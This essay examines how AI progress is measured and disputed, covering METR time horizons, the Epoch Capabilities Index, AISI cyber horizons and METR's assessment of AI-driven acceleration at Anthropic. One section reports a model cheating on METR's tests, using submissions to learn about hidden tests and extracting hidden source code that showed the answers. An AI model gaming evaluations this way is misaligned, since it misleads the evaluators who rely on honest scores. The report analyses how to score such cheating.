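Another dispute is whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) traces the dispute to the philosopher Toby Ord, who observed in 2025 that METR's data fit a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. A constant risk gives an agent a half-life. If it passes half of one-hour tasks, it passes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the next.

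Zhao shows that a horizon curve can't establish whether an agent's failure rate is constant, falls or rises during a task. Suppose the rate is constant within each task, but the agent's half-life is 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. It will pass 73% of 15-minute tasks, 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. Its success rate drops 27 percentage points over the first 15 minutes, but fewer than ten over the whole second hour. The failure rate appears to fall only because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier half. Zhao proves that the curves METR fits are also compatible with a failure rate that rises during a task. Constant, falling and rising rates can all produce the same curve when the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it is for many models.

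An agent that passes half its attempts might have an even chance on every attempt at every task, or it might always pass half the tasks and never pass the rest. It would pass the same task twice in a row a quarter of the time in the first case and half the time in the second. METR's data are closer to the second case. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

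Zhao used these repetitions to look for a falling failure rate and found no evidence of one in any model. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the results suggested a rising rate. On the revised suite, that finding disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. A rising rate might mean that an agent's mistakes compound, or that human time is a loose guide to difficulty. The test also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data.

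The shape of the curve has little effect on the 50% horizon but a large effect on horizons at high reliability. The figures below come from applying each formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The last column uses a Weibull curve, a standard formula for a changing failure rate, with a shape parameter of 0.6, which is at the low end of the values that earlier analyses found for leading models.

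| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's logistic curve (b = 0.6) | Falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 18 seconds | 3 seconds |

Extending the 50% trend doesn't give a dependable estimate of when AI will handle hour-long tasks with 99% reliability. Kwa estimated for METR that measuring the 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

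### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted those attempts as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours. When it discarded them, the horizon was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

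None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it may not be able to do. Excluding the attempts avoids both errors but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Because METR used the trend to help interpret this measurement, the measurement can't serve as independent evidence for the trend.

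### Errors in the human times

The critic Nathan Witkin thinks the data on human times are too poor to support the chart at all. He objects that METR recruited its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional contacts and ended up with only about three successful attempts per task, many by the same people. He calls it "unscientific in the extreme" to generalise from such a sample to all software engineers. He also objects to paying baseliners $50–100 an hour, because people who worked slowly earned more. METR offered bonuses for success and for being the fastest on a task, but someone who did not expect to be the fastest still had a reason to take longer.

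These are fair objections to the estimated length of any particular task, but they don't all bias it in the same direction. People from METR's circle may be faster than typical programmers, which would make the times too short, while hourly pay would make them too long. METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs, since the baseliners were new to the code.

Witkin also suspects that models saw some of the answers in training. He estimates that about a third of the HCAST tasks in the original suite have public solutions. Barry's check on private tasks partly addresses this concern, since most models did about as well without the public tasks. But Barry counted only 28 of 157 HCAST tasks (about 18%) as public, so the check probably still included some of the tasks that worry Witkin.

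The month Witkin's article appeared, Kwa replied to "various criticisms" on METR's site without naming him. Kwa argued that the paper's main result was the slope of the trend, and that errors in the human times can't change it much because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. If people took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice as long and the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow with task length affect the slope only a little. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks are overestimated by a factor of two relative to the shortest, and the error grows steadily in between, the true range is 12.3 doublings. A doubling time of seven months would then become about 7.6 months.

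The same error matters more over a shorter period, as Kwa acknowledges. His colleague Tom Cunningham had pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines, so if METR consistently misjudged their lengths, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. On the revised suite, horizons rose from about five minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is six doublings. If the figure for Opus 4.5 is too high by a factor of two, there were only five doublings, and the doubling time rises from 89 days to 107.

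### The slope and the recent change of pace

The long-run slope is the most reliable feature of the chart. METR estimates a seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 162 to 223 days, and revising the task suite did not change the estimate. Across that interval, horizons grow by a factor of three to five each year. For Witkin's objections to imply slow progress, the errors they point to would have to grow steeply with task length.

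The evidence for a recent acceleration is weaker. For models released since 2023, the interval for the doubling time was 129 to 211 days on the original suite and 107 to 161 days on the revised one, so the two overlap considerably. The figure of about 110 days reported for the November 2026 update is also within the revised suite's interval. Growth since 2023 is probably faster than the seven-month average, but the intervals are too wide to show by how much.

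## Other trend series cited on several sides

METR's data alone can't show how much AI progress has sped up since 2023, so people on several sides also use other series. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from models' scores on dozens of benchmarks. Both people who see AI accelerating and people who think the alarm is overdone cite it.

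### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so the index combines many of them into one scale. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings. Each AI model gets a number for its capability, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty. Each benchmark also has a slope, which describes how quickly its scores rise as models become more capable.

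Epoch AI's *Methodology* combines the three numbers in one formula:

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

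The formula is almost the same as METR's, but Epoch doesn't use human completion times. It estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the models' scores alone.

This works because some models are tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1. On the first, model A scores 50% and model B scores 73%, which puts B ten points above A. On the second, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, which puts C ten points above B. C is therefore 20 points above A, although they never took the same test. Epoch's program does this for all the models and benchmarks at once, looking for the values that best fit all the scores.

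The program returns a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a rating, because scores near the extremes do little to distinguish models. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The units and the zero point are therefore arbitrary, and GPT-5's 15% higher rating doesn't mean it is 15% better.

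Epoch adopted this version of the method in 2026 to get better-justified error estimates, as Alexander Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The method still involves some arbitrary choices. For example, the statistical model can't handle a score of 100%, so Epoch enters it as 99.9%. Based on ARC-AGI alone, a score of 99.9% would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it 22 points above. A model's scores on other benchmarks limit the effect, but Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still affects the results.

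Outsiders can check much of this work. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks and links to the public code. It discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper behind the index, and that DeepMind's safety researchers helped write the paper. Epoch owns the index. Some of the scores come from AI developers, who may report only their best results. Epoch tries to offset this by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes by an outside writer, Anthropic has its own version of the index, but it relies mostly on internal benchmarks and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

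A single overall score also hides differences between fields. Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has the top overall score, 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra's mathematics results are what Epoch would expect from a model with an overall score of 170, but its software results correspond to a score of 164, below Fable 5.1's 167 for software. Someone who cares mainly about AI R&D automation might prefer the software score, since much of that work is programming.

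### Faster than before and still on trend

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A later Epoch analysis starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

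When METR's result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm in May 2026, Marcus tried to calm people by citing the same index, the ECI. He pointed to a graph by Ramez Naam on which Mythos was "not actually far off trend" and called the ECI a broader measure than METR's.

These claims are compatible. The line has been roughly straight since 2024 but is steeper than it was before, so a model can be on trend while AI improves faster than it did in 2023. GPT-6 Astra is on the post-2024 trend. It came out 13 months after GPT-5 and scores 16 points higher, or about 15 points a year. Naam and Marcus are right that the index shows no second acceleration, and Epoch has grounds for reporting the one in 2024.

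The distinction matters for forecasts of runaway progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, says its method could detect the rapid acceleration that some people expect from AI R&D automation, and cites the research for *AI 2027*. Such an acceleration would bend the line upwards again, but a modest bend would take time to show because each score is uncertain. Claude Fable 5, the top model in Epoch's September 2026 table, scored 162.5 with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range as wide as five and a half months of progress at the current rate.

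The first acceleration also depends on the chart's starting point. In Epoch's table, GPT-4 scores 126.2 at its release in March 2023, about 13 points above a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The best model of April 2024 scores only 127.6. A chart that begins with GPT-4 therefore leaves out a large jump and starts with a very slow year, which makes the following period look especially fast.

Reasoning models do not seem to explain all of the change. Between April 2024 and February 2025, the best score among non-reasoning models rose ten points, from GPT-4 Turbo's 127.6 to GPT-4.5's 137.6. That is more than 11 points a year, not far below the reasoning models' 14. The non-reasoning models' overall average is only 6 points a year because they made little progress in the year after GPT-4.

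Comparing two groups of models can't isolate the effect of written reasoning, since the models also differ in other ways. Measuring time horizons without written reasoning comes closer to isolating it. The model has to answer at once, and researchers compare its success with the time people need for the same problems. These horizons also matter to people who worry about alignment, because a human or another AI can read a model's written reasoning to check what it is planning. A model that can solve longer problems without it is harder to supervise.

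### Whether the index confirms METR's trend

By a rough conversion, the two series agree well. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. METR's fit for models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, which is also 4.3 months.

The agreement also shows that the same progress can appear as a straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve in minutes. People who cite the ECI to argue that AI is improving steadily, and people who cite METR's horizon on a linear scale of minutes to argue that it is exploding, differ mostly in their choice of vertical axis.

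The series differ on some individual models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both have an ECI of 150, but Opus 4.5's horizon on METR's revised suite is about 50% longer than GPT-5's. The difference could be due to chance, or it could be real, because METR tests mostly software work and Epoch's benchmarks are more varied.

Epoch says the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. These gains are equal only because of the formula, so the doubt about distances between raw benchmark scores applies here too. Under the logistic curve, a rise from 20% to 50% on a benchmark counts as much as one from 50% to 80%, or from 80% to 94%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and give different distances between models, but the ranking and the general upward trend would probably change little.

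A related problem is that the benchmarks change, because researchers write new ones to distinguish between the models of the day. If scores on a new generation of tests rise sharply, the models may have improved quickly, or the tests may be sensitive to small improvements. Epoch's formula can separate these explanations because it gives each benchmark its own slope, but only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. If the newer ones don't, part of the apparent acceleration could come from the tests.

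METR's chart could have the same fault at about the same time. Its suite combines very short tasks with much longer ones, and the best models moved from the first group to the second as they improved. Long tasks can magnify small gains. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time. Raising its reliability to 95% per step raises that to 60%. METR fits one slope per model across short and long tasks, so its fit can't fully account for this difference between them.

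The corresponding change for the ECI is the wave of benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that appeared around 2024. Reasoning models are strongest in these subjects, so adding such benchmarks to an index tilts it in their favour. Both series could therefore have bent upwards in 2024 partly because the tests changed, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks.

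Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Report Finds AI Capability Growth Is Non-Linear* reports that Epoch checked four measures and found acceleration in the ECI, METR's horizon and a group of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML. WeirdML also has the shallow slope in Epoch's own example. This would be expected if sharper tests had produced part of the acceleration, but one benchmark can't settle the matter. The changed tests also don't explain the long-run rise well, since it appears in nearly every measure.

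### The British cyber horizon

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a time horizon for hacking. The models must find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system, using skills such as reverse engineering. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports 80% horizons, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. The limit understates what the models can do, but it keeps results comparable over time. Without it, the best models pass so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

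In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI did not claim to know whether these results were the start of a faster trend or a one-off.

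AISI could hardly have known from these tasks, because only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and even with the token limit Mythos passed all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 passed five of them every time. AISI also ran both models in two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that take many steps to attack. Mythos completed the 32-step range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos was also the first model to complete the other range, in three of ten attempts. The networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them, so the results don't show how the models would do against a company that actively defends its network.

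To compare its trend with METR's, AISI used METR's 80% horizons for models since late 2024 and found a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos and 4 months with it. AISI's trend supports METR's recent pace better than the ECI does, because AISI used its own tasks and based their difficulty on human experts rather than on the models' scores. But both institutions use the same kind of curve and test many of the same models. AISI's estimate also begins in late 2024, so it can't confirm that progress sped up earlier that year.

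People who aren't AI specialists also cite the figures. In Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, an adviser at the security company Huntress called the news an "alarm bell" and said that AI's offensive cyber abilities were doubling every four months, twice the pace recorded a few months earlier. That reads too much into the revision, because AISI's two estimates are averages over a series of past models. The change from 8 months to 4.7 doesn't mean that AI began improving twice as fast between November and February.

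### Computing power, revenue and adoption

The remaining series track what goes into AI models and how much people use them. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it by multiplying the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of tokens in its training data, then by six. A model with 100 billion adjustable values trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. Epoch publishes such estimates, but developers of closed models often keep the necessary figures secret, so estimates for the newest models are scarcer and less certain.

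Training compute is more useful when combined with the ECI, which can compare models whose training compute differs by a factor of 100,000, according to Epoch AI (2025). If a new model matches an older one's score with a third of the compute, its developers used compute about three times as efficiently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses its capability scores to estimate such efficiency gains and gets results consistent with earlier work. Epoch doesn't use compute to calculate a model's score, so the calculation isn't circular.

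People who expect fast progress can cite rising compute as a reason to expect the trend to continue. Marcus thinks compute could also limit the trend, because developers might run short of chips or energy. Past growth in compute doesn't show which view is right.

Revenue measures what customers will pay for AI. AI companies' combined annual revenue reached tens of billions of dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI (2026), and single data centres cost similar amounts. Published figures can mix earned revenue with projections. Epoch's chart of revenue growth, for example, included Anthropic's reported projections. Companies also often quote an annualised rate, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. If a company's monthly revenue doubles every six months, that rate is about 75% higher than what it earned over the past year.

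People have extrapolated from revenue as boldly as from METR's chart. Marcus mocks one extrapolation that puts Anthropic's 2030 revenue at $2 trillion, comparing it to the belief that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will keep doubling until college. But capability sceptics still have to explain why customers keep paying more for AI systems if those systems are too unreliable to be useful. Some of the spending may be on experiments that companies later drop.

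The US Census Bureau surveys firms about whether they use AI. The share that do suits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but it can't keep doubling like METR's horizon because it can't exceed 100%. Going from 10% to 100% takes only 3.3 doublings, or about a year at 3.6 months per doubling for METR's horizon. The share also counts a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI agents. Slow growth in the share is therefore weak evidence that models have stopped improving, and fast growth could reflect shallow use.

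Each camp leads with the series closest to its own claim. The AI Futures Project starts from task horizons, which are rising steeply, while proponents of the normal-technology view start from adoption, which is rising more slowly. Marcus, who denies that recent models departed from the earlier trend, prefers the ECI, where progress looks like a straight line. The cyber horizon is most useful to a government that has to protect its networks. The table covers the series with published figures.

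| Series | Source of the data | Openness | Latest value | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch's tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports | Public code and scores | 166 for GPT-6 Astra; 14 points a year since September 2024 | People who see acceleration since 2024; Marcus and Naam, who see progress on trend |
| Cyber horizon (80%) | AISI's tests, with experts' times and estimates | Published method and results | Doubling every 4.7 months as of February 2026; the next two models beat the trend | The British government and the security industry |
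| Training compute | Epoch's estimates from what developers disclose | Public estimates, but many developers keep their own figures secret | 100,000-fold range among models the ECI can compare (2025) | People who expect the trend to continue; sceptics who expect shortages |
| AI company revenue | Company figures, press reports and projections | Partial | Tens of billions of dollars a year in total (2025) | People who extrapolate rapid growth; Marcus, as an example of careless extrapolation |

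## What makes a measurement acceptable to rival camps

People who "accept" METR's numbers may mean that they believe METR collected the data honestly and carefully, that they agree on what the data measure, or that they agree the data bear on the question in dispute, such as how soon AI will automate AI research. Someone can trust METR completely and still find its vertical axis meaningless, or find the axis meaningful but think it has little to do with how fast society will change.

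### Trust, meaning and relevance

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis write that some of METR's work was "carried out with exemplary care". They praise the tasks as diverse and often challenging, and recommend reading the paper. But they write that on the chart itself, "the Y-axis simply doesn't make much sense".

Marcus and Davis trust the data but deny that the chart measures anything definite, because the time people need for a job depends on too many things to measure its difficulty. Counting the words in a passage takes longer if the passage is longer. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen spent half a decade on and off writing "Hallelujah", so songwriting has no obvious place on the chart's difficulty axis. If the axis makes no sense, they argue, nobody can use the chart to make predictions about future AI.

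Marcus and Davis call it absurd to say that OpenAI's o3 can do everything a human can do in 1.7 hours, but METR's horizon describes success on only one suite of software tasks. They say METR's paper was careful about this, and they blame METR's blog and social media posts for dropping the qualifications. Their better objection is that GPT-4's four-minute horizon may depend on the choice of tasks. They suspect, though they did not test it, that someone could assemble two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would pass half of each. That 40-fold range is 5.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, the choice of tasks would matter as much as three years of progress.

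The AI Futures Project trusts METR's data as a measure of AI ability and builds forecasts on them. Witkin quotes the project calling METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The project's forecasters admit large weaknesses in their method, but these concern how to extend the trend and what horizon would matter.

Witkin gives METR less credit than Marcus and Davis do. He says METR was open about how unrealistic its tasks are, but less open about how few people it timed and how it found them. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept everything METR says about its data and still consider the chart mostly irrelevant to their argument, which is about how slowly people and organisations adopt new tools.

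Opponents who cite the same chart may share only their trust in the data. The Indian Express describes researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers searching the chart for signs that the boom is fading or accelerating, or just for confirmation of what they already believed. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told the paper that METR's evaluations had been "hugely influential" well beyond the Silicon Valley AI community. His remark is good evidence of the chart's reach, but it doesn't show that these readers agree on what the chart measures.

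### Testing a thermometer without a better thermometer

Anyone who wants to check METR's axis faces an old problem. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang asks how scientists could have known that their thermometers were right. A mercury thermometer works if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. To test that, a scientist has to know the true temperature at each point, and can find it only with a thermometer.

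In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer without relying on any theory of what heat is, by checking whether thermometers of the same type gave the same readings. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred air. The test could not prove that air thermometers showed the true temperature, but it could rule out a type whose readings conflicted.

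METR is in a similar position, since nobody has an independent measure of AI ability to check a time horizon against. Regnault would build several suites by the same recipe and see whether a model gets the same horizon on each. Marcus and Davis in effect predict that time horizons would fail such a test by a factor of up to 40. METR's revision of its suite in January 2026 was a weak version of this test, because most of the tasks stayed the same. Some horizons changed by more than half, which is a lot for a measuring instrument but far less than 40-fold. The revision doesn't settle Marcus and Davis's prediction, because both versions of the suite consisted of software and related technical work, while their example uses much simpler jobs.

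Regnault's method may also explain why people with opposite expectations can use METR's data. Recording whether an agent fixed a bug, and how long a programmer took to fix it, requires no theory of intelligence or opinion about alignment. If METR instead rated how close each model was to general intelligence, the camps would first argue about the definition. METR's approach still assumes that jobs that take people longer are generally harder for AI. Marcus and Davis offer word counting as a counterexample. Ordinary software has done it almost flawlessly for decades, but early versions of GPT failed on passages of only a dozen words.

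### What helps a number win trust

A familiar unit seems to affect how widely a measurement spreads more than whether critics accept it. An investor who has never looked at a benchmark knows what an hour of work is but can't tell whether a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is impressive. Yet Marcus rejects METR's measurements in minutes and cites the ECI, whose units are arbitrary.

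Critics care more about the length of the record than about any single estimate. METR's trend spans horizons from seconds to many hours, so an error in one estimate would barely change its long-run slope.

Published data and code let critics test their objections. Witkin used METR's public code repository to identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the time-horizon suite. He found that eleven of the 35 had public solutions and that the tasks themselves were public in another ten. METR can't publish everything, though, because AI developers might train on the tasks and spoil the test. Marcus and Davis note that most of the problems are unpublished for this reason, and they judge the quality of the collection from the published examples.

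Independence from AI companies is a matter of degree. METR's *Featured Research* page says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access to models and tokens for its work. METR takes no payment from them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but it would struggle to study unreleased models without their cooperation. A company that disliked METR's findings could refuse the next request. Epoch's index has a similar weakness because Google DeepMind funded the paper behind it, but Marcus has still cited the index.

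METR's record of publishing unwelcome results is some evidence that this dependence hasn't made it timid. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of automated research. It criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey that Anthropic relied on, and said the company had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR has also disappointed people who expect fast progress. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, a result that The Indian Express reports AI sceptics seized on. An organisation that only wanted to raise alarm, or only wanted to please its partners, would probably have withheld one of these results.

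These features mainly give a suspicious reader reasons to believe that METR did the work honestly and carefully. None of them makes people agree on what a number measures. METR's chart has most of them, and Marcus and Davis still think its axis is arbitrary.

### Numbers in place of personal trust

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that experts rely on strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders do not trust them personally. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed detailed rules for weighing the costs and benefits of dams and other water projects largely because railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies kept challenging its plans. British actuaries in the 19th century had more secure standing and resisted such rules. They told Parliament that no formula could replace experience and discretion in judging an insurance company's finances.

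METR is in a similar position to the Corps. It is a small group from the AI safety world, and readers who think that world exaggerates the danger have little reason to defer to its opinions. They can instead rely on its published procedure for turning passes and failures into minutes. The procedure still requires some judgment. METR had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, for example, but it published the result of each option, so readers could see how much the choice mattered.

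In climate science, one doubter went further and repeated the measurement himself. Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had criticised earlier records of global temperature. He founded the Berkeley Earth project to reanalyse the data, using many more weather stations than earlier groups. A foundation run by Charles Koch, an industrialist who has funded opposition to climate policy, paid for part of the work. In 2011 the team found that land temperatures had risen by about 1°C since the 1950s, close to the figure in the records Muller had doubted. It made its data and methods public.

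Muller changed his mind and, the following year, attributed nearly all the warming to people. Anthony Watts, a blogger who had long questioned the quality of weather stations, had promised to accept the result even if it proved him wrong, but when it came he objected to the methods and to its release before peer review. Muller still argued that others blamed climate change for far too much. People also continued to disagree about how much the planet would warm and what governments should do about it.

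Muller and his opponents agreed on what a temperature is before Berkeley Earth began, and were arguing mostly about whether earlier scientists had chosen and corrected their data properly. A sceptical replication of METR's work would lack that advantage. If Marcus and Davis repeated METR's tests and got the same horizons, they could still say that the horizons don't measure anything specific.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

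In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published the results on 5 November. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, staff surveys and figures on how much code Anthropic was producing. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic turned down a few of their requests for data.

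The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models' scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's looser overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

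That judgement covers only well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned Anthropic may not have sped up as much on messy work, which is harder to define and grade. METR also warned that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable than it is.

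METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this share very uncertain. On that estimate, if Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but, on METR's account, could not explain why it had lasted.

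Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company as much. For example, a programmer who writes code 12 times as quickly may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

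Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the removed material could help other AI developers move faster. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and could tell readers when a finding depended on missing evidence.

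The Indian Express reports METR's warning that, as a consequence, "the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal". In Porter's terms, METR resembles the actuaries more than the Corps of Engineers, because it asks outsiders to trust the discretion of people who have seen the evidence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team, although the group concluded that the pace had doubled.

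### Who accepted the result

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds and because publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

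Anthropic's earlier public statements made its progress look slower, although a reader might suspect it of wanting to look fast because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its August risk report said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", which mattered because the company's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling caused by AI. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated 1.97 from the private numbers, which is too close to 2 to distinguish with data this noisy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic later said in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the threshold.

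Most of the prominent people who accepted METR's result already worked on AI risk. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, said he had been seriously wrong. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded from the public report and Anthropic's policy that the company had probably crossed its threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz also accepted the finding, but was surprised that so many people were surprised, since the AI companies had been saying much the same. Several forecasters brought their dates forward.

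The economist Karthik Tadepalli came closest to doing what Muller did. He set out to cast doubt on the result by checking what he could with public data, and Rodriguez reports that he ended up convinced.

Others accepted the scores but explained them differently. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the acceleration to about 1.4 times. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's public graph without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted well.

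dprkay reads the graph as showing a recent trend of 29 points a year on the AECI, which puts the earlier trend at about 15. Growth at 1.4 times the earlier rate would be about 21 points a year. Over one year, the two accounts therefore differ by only about eight points, a jump that a single unusually strong model could produce. Their predictions for later years differ more, because Anthropic can't count on a similar jump every year.

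| Estimate | What it is based on | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in its September document on Claude Opus 5.5 | Models available at the time | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, in its later document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | Index scores without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| METR's fit | Index scores including the newest internal models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
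| METR's overall judgement | All its evidence, including what Anthropic removed | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| dprkay | Public graph, with a jump at Mythos and no Sonnet models | 1.63 times |
| Ord | Index scores, with a one-off jump for Mythos | About 1.4 times |

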